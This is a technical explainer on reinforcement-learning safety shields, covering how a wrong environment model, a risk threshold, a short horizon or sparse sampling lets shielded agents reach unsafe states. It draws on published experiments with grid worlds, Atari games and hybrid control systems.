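# Safety violations by reinforcement-learning shields with wrong environment models

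## What a shield guarantees and how its model enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, called episodes, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. This is a problem where mistakes can cause serious harm, because an agent learns from a penalty for crashing only after it has crashed. Even full training does not guarantee that the agent will avoid unsafe actions.

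A shield is a program that blocks or replaces an agent's action when, according to a model of the environment, the action is too dangerous. (Control engineers build similar devices for continuous machines and call them safety filters.) The advantage of a shield over penalties is its mathematical proof of safety. But the proof applies to the model, which engineers learn from data, sample or simplify. Where the model and the environment differ, an agent can reach an unsafe state even when its shield runs exactly as designed.

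*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) is the standard starting point. It adapts shields from earlier research on reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs, and describes the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a reward for each transition, and a transition function that gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent has to learn a good policy without knowing the transition function.

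The safety specification is the formal statement of what must never happen. Alshiekh and colleagues write it in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". A specification counts as a safety specification here only if every sequence of events that violates it has a finite beginning after which nothing can undo the violation. "The tank never runs dry" meets this condition, but "the drone eventually arrives" does not, since no finite stretch of flight proves it false.

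### Computing the shield

A shield has to act before the damage is done, often long before. A car heading for a cliff must brake while it is still on solid ground, and to work out when, the shield needs an environment model. Alshiekh and colleagues use a coarse one, which they call an abstraction: a finite list of which observations can follow which actions, without probabilities. They then treat safety as a game against the environment, in which the environment always produces the worst outcome that the model allows. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, describe the solution as a backward search:

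1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. Find each state from which, whatever action the agent takes, some outcome in the model leads to a marked state. Mark it as well.
3. Repeat the search until a pass adds nothing new.
4. In the states that remain, allow exactly those actions whose every modelled outcome stays among the remaining states.

Game theorists call the states left at the end the winning region. Each has at least one allowed action, so an agent that starts in the region always has a safe move. The search takes time proportional to the size of the model. In the review's example, a drone flies between buildings in a gusty southwest wind. One cell with no building on it is still marked unsafe, because from there the wind can push the drone into a wall whichever way it steers.

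Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second, the inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second adds 6 litres, which takes the level from 93 to 99. The model omits the heater's energy use, which the agent is supposed to learn to reduce, because a shield needs only the features that affect safety.

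Designers can place the shield before the agent, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. The placement affects how well the agent learns, but not which actions count as safe.

### The conditional guarantee

The proof establishes that if every sequence of observations and actions that the real environment can produce is also possible in the model, and the agent starts in the winning region, then the agent never violates the specification, regardless of what it has learned. The guarantee still holds if the model also allows behaviour that never occurs in reality. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) notes the dependence on the model in a parenthesis, saying that a shield enforces decisions that are safe "within the assumed model".

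Alshiekh and colleagues state explicitly that their construction counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the shield. They need this rule because the shield has to work only in environments that conform to the model. After such behaviour, the shield's internal record is in what they call a paradise state, where the game is permanently won. Their definitions imply that the shield allows every action from then on. The software of Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, instead translates each new observation into a model state and looks up the allowed actions again, so it resumes blocking actions after behaviour outside the model, provided that the agent survived.

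Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. This is good for learning, but it makes the premise more demanding, because the shield has no safety margin beyond what the model already contains. If the tank's inflow could really reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres, which the shield permits, could bring the level to 102 litres.

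Besides the transitions, the labels that mark states as unsafe can be wrong, and so can the mapping from raw observations to model states. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision" and still depend on a vision system that may misclassify the object ahead.

In the experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues, which included two grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shielded agents did not violate their specifications. However, they describe the grid-world model as precise, so those runs show that the construction works when its assumption about the model holds, but not how often that assumption holds elsewhere.

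### A corridor with one missing transition

A simple example is a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with a pit in cell 0. The agent can move left or right, and in the model each move covers exactly one cell, except that moving right at cell 4 leaves the agent where it is. The search starts by marking cell 0. Cell 1 stays unmarked because the agent can move right from it to cell 2, so the search stops after one pass. The winning region is cells 1 to 4, and the only action the shield blocks there is "left" at cell 1.

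Suppose the real corridor matches the model except that "left" moves the agent two cells 10% of the time. At cell 2, the shield permits "left" because the move always ends safely in cell 1 in the model, so the shield calculates zero risk of falling into the pit. The real risk is 10%. An agent that makes this move from cell 2 ten times has a 65% chance of falling in at least once. If there is a reward in cell 1, learning will steer the agent towards this move.

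The two-cell slip is a missing transition, a change of state that can happen in the environment but not in the model. Adding it to the model leaves the winning region at cells 1 to 4, because the agent can still move right from each of them, but the shield now also blocks "left" at cell 2. This kind of absolute shield blocks any action that could have a bad outcome, so it doesn't matter whether the model gives the slip a probability of 10% or 0.1%.

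The opposite error, a model that exaggerates the danger, preserves the safety guarantee but can reduce performance. Suppose that "left" always moves the agent one cell, but the model also includes a two-cell slip. The shield blocks "left" at cells 1 and 2, so an agent that starts further right can never reach cell 1 or collect a reward there. It also cannot fall into the pit, because the model includes everything that can really happen.

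That asymmetry holds only until the model exaggerates so much that no action counts as safe. The winning region is then empty, and there is no guarantee left to preserve. In that case, a practical shield switches to a fallback policy, often a rule such as "take the least dangerous action", and a distorted model can rank the actions wrongly. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a simulated aircraft task, where more pessimistic models did not always produce safer policies. The paper's explanation is that the agent found an imperfect route early, the pessimistic model made less explored routes look worse, and the shield then kept the agent on the route it knew.

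### Risk thresholds and horizons

Blocking every action with any chance of a bad outcome is often too strict. A drone in traffic, for example, cannot rule out every collision. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues therefore introduced shields that work with probabilities in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018). These shields need two further settings. The risk threshold is the highest estimated probability of a violation at which the shield still allows an action. The horizon is the number of future steps over which the shield checks for a violation. Koenighofer and colleagues explain that the horizon is usually finite because an event with even a tiny chance at every step will almost surely happen given unlimited time, so a shield that looked ahead forever would be nearly as strict as one that allows no risk.

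In the notation of Pranger and Könighofer, slightly simplified, the risk of taking action *a* in state *s* with horizon *h* is

risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s*, *a*, *s′*) · m(*s′*, *h* − 1),

where the sum runs over all possible next states *s′*, P is the transition probability in the model, and m(*s′*, *h* − 1) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from *s′* in the remaining steps. The formula thus assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the current action. Agents often do not, which is one reason why a probabilistic shield can let violations through even when its model is right.

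If the agent moves "left" at cell 2, it lands in the pit with probability 0.1, where the risk is 1, and in cell 1 with probability 0.9, from which it can walk away at no risk. The total risk is 10%, so a shield with a threshold of 5% blocks the move. But the size of the slip probability now matters, which it did not before, and someone has to estimate it. Suppose an engineer records twenty "left" moves and uses the observed frequency of slips. There is a 39% chance that the record contains at most one slip. The estimate is then 5% or less, and the shield permits the move even though its true risk is twice the threshold.

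Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) identify this weakness of single-number estimates in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They propose learning a set of transition probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence, and shielding against the worst member of the set. The guarantee then assumes that the set contains the true probabilities, rather than that the model is right. Data can support this assumption with a stated confidence, but it remains an assumption. Brorholt and colleagues also work with intervals, but they take the list of possible transitions as given and learn only the probabilities. If that list omits the two-cell slip, widening the intervals around the other transitions does not add it.

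*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) explains that traditional shields need a complete model to give long-term guarantees, while an existing alternative that works without one typically looks only one or a few steps ahead. The paper's own method tries to look further ahead by learning to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely.

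### Counting violations

A violation is an event in the real or test environment that breaks the specification while the shield is active. Researchers count violations in several ways, and the totals are not interchangeable. At a rate of one violation per thousand steps, about 18% of 200-step episodes contain a violation if the steps are independent. An agent that falls into a pit and stays there for fifty steps may be counted as committing one violation or fifty. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for testing policies whose inner workings are hidden, adds up a safety cost over the episode and records a violation only if the sum exceeds a budget, so an episode with a few minor breaches can pass. It also counts an episode as a failure if the agent does not achieve its task. Otherwise, an agent could earn a perfect safety record by ending every episode immediately.

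It also matters whether the count of violations covers training or the finished policy. Brorholt and colleagues report both the running total of unsafe episodes during training and the probability that the final policy produces an unsafe episode. The training totals need careful reading because, 5% of the time, their algorithm ignores the shield and picks a random action from the full list to gather data about actions the shield would otherwise block. A violation after such a step is not evidence against the shield's model.

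### What zero failures show

Many experiments with shields report no violations at all, and the strength of that result depends on the number of trials. If each trial fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for *p*. The answer is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

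*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The bound is about 9.5% for 30 trials without a failure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives 13.9% for 20 trials and 5.8% for 50, and approximates the bound as 3/*n* for *n* trials. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995. A single failure in 30 trials raises the bound from 9.5% to 14.9%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial produced no harm, and the same warning applies to shields.

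The formula also shows why a cautious shield needs so much data. Twenty recorded "left" moves without a slip are compatible with a slip rate of up to 13.9%, so a shield that uses this bound and a 5% threshold still has to block "left" at cell 2. Blocking the move would be correct, since the true slip rate is 10%.

Independence is the easiest condition for experiments to break. GS and colleagues restart the simulator for every episode with a newly drawn state and new noise, so that nothing carries over. Steps within one episode are not independent, so 30 episodes of 200 steps count as 30 trials, not 6,000. Training episodes are not independent either, because the policy changes from one to the next. Trials on physical robots often share an operator or a set-up, which makes their outcomes dependent.

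Even a large number of independent trials bounds the failure rate only for the policy and environment tested. If the policy never moves left at cell 2, its clean record provides no evidence about that move. The test environment matters at least as much as the policy. Pranger and Könighofer generate the shield's model automatically from the simulator in which the agent trains, a sensible way to make shields easy to use. In their test on slippery ground beside lava, the shielded agents committed only a few violations. But the model and simulator agree by construction, so such a test cannot reveal model error. Thirty thousand clean episodes in a simulated corridor where "left" always covers one cell would put no bound on the risk at cell 2 of the real corridor.

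## Violations that occur even when the model is right

A shield with a perfect environment model can still let an agent reach an unsafe state. The risk threshold may be above zero, the horizon may be too short, the agent may be in a state where every action is dangerous, or the safety specification may omit the harm. A violation is therefore evidence of model error only if none of these explanations fits.

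### How accepted risk adds up

A risk threshold of 1% applies to each decision separately, so the total risk can be much higher. If an agent makes 200 decisions and each carries an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. This assumes that the agent takes the maximum allowed risk every time, which training encourages wherever riskier actions earn more reward.

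In a small example from Heck and colleagues, a shield with an exactly correct model still lets an agent exceed the risk limit. The agent passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can choose between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of immediate failure. In the third, a 10% chance of failure is unavoidable. Suppose the limit on total risk is 20%, and the shield also uses 20% as its threshold for each action. In the first state, the shield calculates the risk of the risky action as 19%, because the agent faces 10% now and, if it survives, another 10% at the end. The calculation gives 19% again in the second state, so the shield allows the risky action both times. An agent that takes both fails with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The total exceeds the limit because each calculation assumes the safest behaviour afterwards and ignores the risk already taken.

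Heck and colleagues also tested a variant of the shield introduced by Jansen and colleagues, which blocks an action if its risk is too far above that of the safest alternative. Although the shield and the environment used the same MDP, the shielded agent exceeded the limit on total risk in 12 of 36 combinations of task, agent and limit. The worst case was an agent that pursued reward without regard to safety in a power-management task. The shield allowed almost every action, and the risk of failure was 47.9% whether the limit was 1%, 5% or 20%, the same as without a shield.

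One solution is to limit the total risk and divide it among the steps. *RECREG* (2026), which presents a shielding method that can fall back on a recovery policy, includes a proof that the agent stays within the total limit if the limits for the individual steps add up to no more than that total and the recovery policy is safe enough from the start. The proof relies on the fact that the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their chances. With a total of 5% and 200 steps, an equal split allows 0.025% per step.

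Heck and colleagues instead built shields that take the agent's history into account. One kept the power-management agent within all three limits while allowing 79% to 91% of its actions. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also guarantees a limit on total risk and proves that agents trained with its shield can earn close to the best possible reward. However, designers must know the safety-relevant dynamics of the environment to use this shield.

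Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always keep every agent within a given risk limit and also leave alone every agent that is already within it. Their proof uses an example like this one. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal door, and the acceptable risk of death is 50%. An agent that would choose the fatal door in only one of the rooms is within the limit, while an agent that would choose it in both is certain to die. When an agent reaches for the fatal door in the first room, the shield cannot tell which kind of agent it is, because that depends on what the agent would have done in the other room.

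### Dangers beyond the horizon

A shield with a short horizon can allow an action whose consequences arrive later. Brorholt and colleagues varied the horizon from 6 to 200 steps while keeping the risk threshold at 5%. In their crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. In their gravity task, it collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in. The results for the final policies included:

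| Horizon (steps) | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.61 | 40.1% | 9.57 |
| 25 | 21.5% | 22.16 | 40.1% | 9.57 |
| 75 | 6.9% | 13.55 | 40.1% | 9.57 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.27 | 0% | 5.12 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.24 | 0% | 5.12 |

The crossroads result changes abruptly as the horizon grows because the agent makes only one important choice. With a horizon of 75 steps or less, the shield allowed the dangerous road, and by the time the danger came within the horizon, the agent could no longer switch. In the gravity task, violations fell gradually, but the agent also lost most of its reward. Part of the drop in violations may come from a stricter test rather than better foresight, since the same 5% threshold applies to the risk over more steps when the horizon is longer.

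These shields used learned probabilities, so their models were not perfect. But Brorholt and colleagues used the same learning method at every horizon, so the horizon probably caused the differences.

### States with no safe action left

Sometimes every available action is risky, and a correct model can only help the shield find the least dangerous one. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the game *Snake* with two snakes moving through corridors. At one crossing, both corridors open to the agent carry a risk of collision, depending on where the other snake turns. The shield allows only the safer corridor and recalculates the risks once the other snake has moved. The agent could still collide with the other snake even if the model were correct.

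A shield with a risk threshold can itself lead an agent into a state where every action's risk exceeds the threshold. For example, it may allow an action with a 4% risk that, by bad luck, leads there. The shield of Brorholt and colleagues then allows any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest available.

How often these violations occur depends on the shield's design. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) aim for shields that have a safe action available in every state, a property called realizability. A proof of realizability covers every state in the model, whereas testing covers only the states the agent reaches.

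An overly pessimistic model also makes a shield use such a fallback often, so frequent use does not show that the agent was trapped. Early in training, the shields of Brorholt and colleagues mostly used their fallback rule because they had so little data that every action looked unsafe.

### A shield that looks ahead in the game itself

Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, avoided model error by using the environment itself as the model. Atari games run in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console. Their shield tries out possible moves in the emulator, then rolls the game back.

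The full version of the paper by Giacobbe and colleagues defines 43 safety properties for about 30 games. Some are general, such as not losing a life, while others apply to one game, such as not being hit by a car in *Freeway*. The researchers tested agents trained with five algorithms (A3C, Ape-X, DQN, IQN and Rainbow). They started each game 30 times, each time with a different number of idle moves. Play was then deterministic, so each start led to one playthrough. Of the 43 properties, 24 were violated by every agent, and only four were fully satisfied by all of them.

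The researchers then gave the DQN and IQN agents a shield that looks five steps ahead. Before each move, the shield searches for a safe continuation, trying the agent's preferred moves first, and blocks any action that has none. If no action has a safe continuation, the agent's original choice goes ahead.

This eliminated all violations of what Giacobbe and colleagues call shallow properties, meaning those whose violations can still be avoided at some point in the last 10 frames before they happen. The researchers' poster lists four, which concern overheating the gun in *Assault*, stepping out of bounds in *Double Dunk*, fuel in *Gravitar* and surfacing too early in *Seaquest*. Looking three steps ahead was enough to prevent violations of the properties they considered simple. The shield also prevented violations of some harder properties that the agents already satisfied in most playthroughs.

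For 26 properties with DQN and 21 with IQN, none of the 30 playthroughs was safe, with or without the shield. The published summary by Giacobbe and colleagues, which covers 42 properties and six agents, shows a similar result, with the number of properties that no agent satisfied falling only from 24 to 22.

The shield's short horizon is a better explanation for these failures than a wrong model of the game. A wrong model cannot be the cause, because the shield checked the very states that the game would go on to produce. In *Bowling*, hundreds of frames can pass between a bad throw and the moment the ball misses the pins, so a shield that looks five steps ahead reacts too late. Looking further ahead soon requires too much computation. With all 18 Atari actions available, there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of five moves and 3.6 trillion of ten. The shield usually finds a safe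 sequence long before it has tried them all, but in the worst case the number it must try grows exponentially with the horizon.

Some of the properties are also very demanding, such as one in *Bowling* that treats every throw other than a strike as unsafe. Giacobbe and colleagues did not determine for each remaining property whether a longer horizon would have helped or whether the agent had no safe option. The shield's formal guarantee held in either case, because it requires a safe action only when a safe five-step continuation exists.

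A mislabelled state could cause a violation even though the emulator predicts every transition correctly. The researchers detected some unsafe events with programs that examine pixels on the screen, and they warn that these labels are the most prone to mistakes.

*Assault* also shows the effect of a specification that is too narrow. The player loses a life by overheating the gun but can also die in other ways, so a shield that only prevents overheating can work perfectly while the agent keeps dying. Those deaths are not strictly violations, because they do not break the specification, but a researcher who counts lost lives would record them as failures of the shield.

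Later Atari shields, such as the one in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), look ahead with a learned world model instead of the emulator, so prediction errors can also cause violations.

### Finding the cause of a violation

The most direct way to test whether model error causes a shield's violations is to give the same shield the true model, change nothing else, and see whether the violations disappear. When Brorholt and colleagues did this in the gravity task, 4.5% of episodes were unsafe with the true model and about 4% with the learned one, compared with 99.2% without a shield. Errors in the learned probabilities therefore do not explain the remaining violations. In the aircraft task, the agent behaved slightly more riskily with the learned model than with the true one, so model error may have contributed there.

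*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) gives a less controlled comparison between a shield with a learned model and one that looks ahead in the real simulator. In a grid world, the learned-model shield let through an average of 0.30 violations per test episode on a fixed map and 4.50 on randomly generated maps, while the simulator-based shield let through none. But the true simulator did not prevent violations in a driving task where the car repeated its previous command half the time. The averages there were 0.18 for the learned model and 0.22 for the simulator. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the model, because the simulator-based shield also rounded the car's acceleration to one of four values and checked 1,024 possible futures at each step, whereas the learned-model shield checked at most 20.

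A second test is to lengthen the shield's horizon. If violations become rarer, the shorter horizon caused at least some of them. In Brorholt and colleagues' aircraft experiments, episodes last 20 steps, so a horizon of 25 covers the whole episode. The final policy was still unsafe in 8.3% of episodes at every horizon from 25 to 200, so a short horizon does not explain the violations.

Researchers can also compare the predicted risk with the observed frequency of violations. The prediction should be the risk of the agent's actual policy, including the shield, calculated in the shield's model, rather than the shield's own estimate. If that risk is 5%, about 10 of 200 independent episodes should be unsafe. If 25 are, the model is probably wrong. If the predicted risk is exactly zero, a single violation refutes the model, as long as the labels are correct.

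Brorholt and colleagues did not report this comparison. They calculated the final policy's risk in the true model and separately measured the average difference between the true and learned transition probabilities. That average can be small even when the learned model contains a fatal error. For example, if a model covers 1,000 pairs of states and actions and its only error is omitting a 10% chance of slipping in one pair, the average error is 0.0001.

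The most specific test is to go back to the last state in which a safe action really existed and check what the model predicted for the action that the shield allowed. If the model gave the transition that followed zero probability, the cause is a missing transition. If the probability was positive but too low, the cause is a bad estimate. The last transition before the violation is often the wrong one to check. For example, when a car goes over a cliff at full speed, even a poor model may predict its final second correctly.

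These studies usually vary the horizon and compare the shield with one that has access to the true model or simulator, both of which are easy to do in simulation. None of the studies reports tracing individual violations back to a transition in the model, although Heck and colleagues and Giacobbe and colleagues had no need to because their models and environments were identical. A physical robot has no true model to substitute, so researchers have to rely more on observed frequencies and on tracing individual failures.

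## Unsafe states missed between sampled points

A designer can compute a faulty shield even from a perfect simulator. The backward search marks states one at a time, which works for a corridor of five cells but not for a car, whose position and speed can take infinitely many values. Designers therefore divide the possible states into a grid of small cells and run the search on those. The search needs a list of the cells that can follow each cell under each action. If the list omits one, the shield is missing a transition even though the simulator is correct. The designer could have found this transition by starting the simulator from a different point, whereas recorded data may lack an event because it never occurred during recording.

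### Building the list from samples

The problem is hardest in hybrid systems, which combine smooth motion with sudden jumps, like a ball that flies and bounces. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the group behind the 2026 adaptive shields, defines cell B as a possible successor of cell A if at least one state in A can lead to a state in B. The paper proves that a shield computed from the exact list of successors is also safe in the continuous system.

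No algorithm can work out the exact list for every hybrid system, and the list is hard to derive even for simple systems. Brorholt's (2022) master's thesis on the same method, *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, describes an attempt to derive it algebraically for a bouncing ball. Mathematical software returned equations hundreds of lines long and no usable answer.

The alternative is to simulate, an approach that goes by the name of the "barbaric method". For each cell and each action, the algorithm of Brorholt and colleagues takes these steps:

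1. Place *n* evenly spaced points along each dimension of the cell, which makes *n*ᵏ points in *k* dimensions.
2. Apply the action at each point and simulate until the agent's next decision.
3. Record the cell in which each simulation ends.
4. Treat the recorded cells, and no others, as the possible successors.

When an outcome is random, the designer can sample the random quantity as another dimension or use its worst value, which for the ball is the greatest loss of speed at a bounce.

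If the simulator is correct, every recorded transition is real, but some real transitions may be missing from the record. The grid has the opposite effect and exaggerates the danger, because the search assumes at every step that the agent could be at the worst point in its cell. Brorholt and colleagues expect this pessimism to offset small sampling errors, and often it will. A missed successor does no harm if it is safe, or if the samples include another unsafe successor of the same action. The shield wrongly allows an action only when the samples include none of the unsafe cells that the action can lead to.

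### An unsafe successor that the samples miss

Suppose an agent moves along a line divided into cells of width 1, and danger begins at *x* = 2. The agent can stay where it is or advance by 1.2. The designer samples the cell [0, 1) at 0 and 0.5. Advancing from these points leads to 1.2 and 1.7, both in the cell [1, 2), which is safe because the agent can stay there. The shield therefore allows the agent to advance from anywhere in [0, 1). But advancing from 0.8 or above takes the agent to 2 or beyond. If starting points are spread evenly over the cell, one advance in five ends in danger, although the risk in the shield's model is zero.

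A sample just below 1 would land just short of 2.2 and expose the problem. Sampling the edges is enough here because a start further right always ends further right, and everything beyond 2 is dangerous. Edge samples would miss the danger if the action instead took *x* to 1.5 + 2.4*x*(1 − *x*), which peaks at 2.1 in the middle of the cell. Both would land at about 1.5, but every start between about 0.30 and 0.70 would end beyond 2. A third sample in the middle would catch this peak, but even thirty samples could miss a narrower one.

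To rule out hidden peaks, the designer needs a limit on how quickly the outcome can change with the starting point. Suppose two starts a distance *d* apart never end more than *L* · *d* apart, where *L* is called a Lipschitz constant. If every start in the cell is within *r* of a sample, every true outcome is within *L* · *r* of a sampled one, so the designer can add that margin to each sampled landing point. When the agent advances by 1.2, *L* is 1, and the samples at 0 and 0.5 leave some starts almost 0.5 away. The margin extends the landing point at 1.7 to 2.2, so the shield blocks the action. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) uses a similar margin for linear systems. It considers only paths from the centre of each cell, but requires them to satisfy the constraints with enough room to cover every other start in the cell.

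This remedy fails when the state jumps suddenly. If a ball is about to land, a tiny difference in its height can determine whether it is still falling or already rising a tenth of a second later. The two velocities point in opposite directions however close the starting heights were, so no finite *L* exists.

The algorithm can also miss unsafe states between decisions, because it records only where each simulation ends. Brorholt notes that the ball could pass through an unsafe cell between two decisions as long as it did not end up in one. This was harmless in the ball example, but an agent that advances from 1.0 to 2.2 could cross a forbidden strip, and the list of successors would not show it. One solution is to make the violation permanent in the model, so that it is still visible at the next decision.

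### Violations in the case studies

In the bouncing-ball task, a player decides ten times a second whether to hit a ball. A hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up and not falling faster than 4 metres per second. The ball loses between 3% and 15% of its speed at each bounce. A safety violation occurs when the ball is dead, meaning it is within a centimetre of the ground and moving at 1 metre per second or less.

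Brorholt and colleagues tested each shield for a million episodes with an agent that chose actions at random. They also built shields for a car following another car, an industrial voltage converter and an industrial oil pump. In the table of selected results, "No shield" means that the search classed even the starting state as unsafe.

| System | Cell size | Number of cells | Samples per dimension | Computing time | Unsafe episodes |
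|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.02 | 900,000 | 2 | 1 min 50 s | At least one |
| Ball | 0.02 | 900,000 | 4 | 2 min 14 s | None |
| Ball | 0.02 | 900,000 | 16 | 11 min 3 s | None |
| Ball | 0.01 | 3.6 million | 2 | 16 min 49 s | None |
| Ball | 0.01 | 3.6 million | 4 | 19 min | None |
| Car | 1 | 190,000 | 2 | 1 min 50 s | No shield |
| Car | 0.5 | 1.5 million | 2 | 13 min 16 s | None |
| Converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 2 | 41 s | None |
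| Converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 3 | 1 min 50 s | No shield |
| Converter | 0.02 | 1.7 million | 3 | 8 min 59 s | None |
| Oil pump | 0.2 | 280,000 | 2 | 3 min 7 s | No shield |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | 4 | 5 h 23 min | None |

Only the first shield in the table let the agent reach an unsafe state. Missed successors are the likely cause, because the shield accepted no risk and had no horizon, and the test used the same physics as the shield. When the shield used four samples per dimension instead of two, on the same grid, the test found no unsafe runs. However, the paper doesn't report how many runs were unsafe in the first test. If the true rate was one in a million, a second test of the same shield would have had a 37% chance of finding no unsafe runs.

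The paper slightly overstates its statistical result for the ball. It gives a 99% confidence interval for the probability of a safe episode, with a lower bound of 99.9999%. By the zero-failure formula, a million episodes without a safety violation support a lower bound of only about 99.9995%, which is the figure the paper gives for the other three systems. A lower bound of 99.9999% would require about 4.6 million such episodes.

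A more serious limitation is that the researchers tested the shield with random actions. Every successful hit in this task adds energy to the ball, and a random player swings at about half its opportunities, so it probably keeps the ball's energy high enough that the shield seldom has to act. The researchers chose random actions because a trained agent might have learned to play safely and so rarely triggered the shield.

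The thesis also tests a shield with 16 samples per dimension on a harder case, an agent that never swings unless the shield forces it to. The shield forced about 69 swings per two-minute run, and Brorholt observed no violations. However, the thesis's evaluations used 1,000 runs at a time, and 1,000 runs without a violation only show that the failure rate is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

Direct evidence shows that shields with no recorded safety violations had missing transitions. Brorholt computed a ball shield from 16 samples per cell and again from 256. The two shields differed in 88 of 520,000 cells, where the 16-sample shield allowed actions that the denser sampling showed to be potentially unsafe. Because the grid overestimates danger, some of those actions may have been harmless in practice.

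For the voltage converter on the coarsest grid, two samples per dimension produced a shield that passed a million episodes, but three or four samples showed that no shield was possible on that grid. The first shield existed only because the sampling had missed transitions. It probably passed because the coarse cells made the converter look more dangerous than it was, which partly offset the missed transitions, so the result is not a reason to trust the shield. A designer who finds that no shield is possible and then reduces the number of samples may get one, but only because the sampling now misses the transitions that ruled it out.

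### Smaller cells or more samples

For the ball, either doubling the samples from two to four per dimension or halving the cell size was enough to produce a test with no safety violations. The extra samples added 24 seconds of computing time, while the smaller cells added 15 minutes.

Brorholt and colleagues also measured how complete the lists were. They drew 100 million random states of the ball, applied a random action to each and checked whether the list contained the resulting transition. Three samples per dimension gave an accuracy above 99% for cells of size 1 or smaller, and adding samples helped more than shrinking the cells.

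A calculation in one dimension suggests why. Suppose that an action stretches distances by a factor of at most *L* and has no peaks. If the designer places *n* evenly spaced samples from edge to edge of a cell of width *γ*, neighbouring samples land at most *Lγ*/(*n* − 1) apart. They cannot skip a cell if this distance is no more than *γ*, which holds when *n* is at least *L* + 1. The cell width cancels out because shrinking the cells reduces this distance by the same proportion. In two dimensions, the states reachable from a cell can form a slanted shape whose corner enters a neighbouring cell between samples, so some misses remain.

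Even 99% accuracy would mean about 12 unlisted transitions in a two-minute run of the ball, which contains 1,200 decisions. Most of those transitions must be harmless, or violations would be common. The list's completeness matters most at the edge of the safe region, and an average over random states is a poor measure of it there.

Smaller cells also make the search less conservative. On their coarser grids, the car and the oil pump had no shield. More samples cannot fix this, because they can only add transitions to the list, which may cause the search to reject more actions but never fewer.

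Both remedies require much more computation as the number of variables grows. In *k* dimensions, halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 2ᵏ, and doubling the samples per dimension multiplies the simulations per cell by the same factor. The oil pump, which had the most dimensions, took 32 minutes with two samples per dimension and more than five hours with four.

The researchers compared their sampling method with JuliaReach, a program that avoids missing successors by computing a set guaranteed to contain all of them. With cells of size 0.01, JuliaReach took 41 hours to produce a ball shield, about 130 times as long as sampling with four points per dimension. With a coarser time step, it ran for more than 24 hours and then classified the starting state as unsafe. The shield from the 41-hour run was slightly more restrictive than the sampled one, but the two largely agreed.

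### Shielding during or after training

A designer can switch the shield on during training (pre-shielding) or add it to an agent that has already learned without one (post-shielding). Brorholt and colleagues found that pre-shielded agents performed better. In the car task, the pre-shielded agent had an average cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for a post-shielded agent whose shield chose at random among the allowed actions. Choosing the replacement actions to minimise cost lowered the post-shielded agent's average only to 10,768, and the shield then intervened more often.

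The thesis shows the same pattern for the ball. After 12,000 training runs, the pre-shielded agent needed about 37 swings to keep the ball alive for two minutes, while post-shielded agents needed between 64 and 69. An unshielded agent with a heavy penalty for violations needed about 40 swings but still let the ball die about six times per 1,000 runs. With a light penalty, the agent learned to do nothing, and the ball died about five times per run. When a shield was added to that agent, the shield made every swing.

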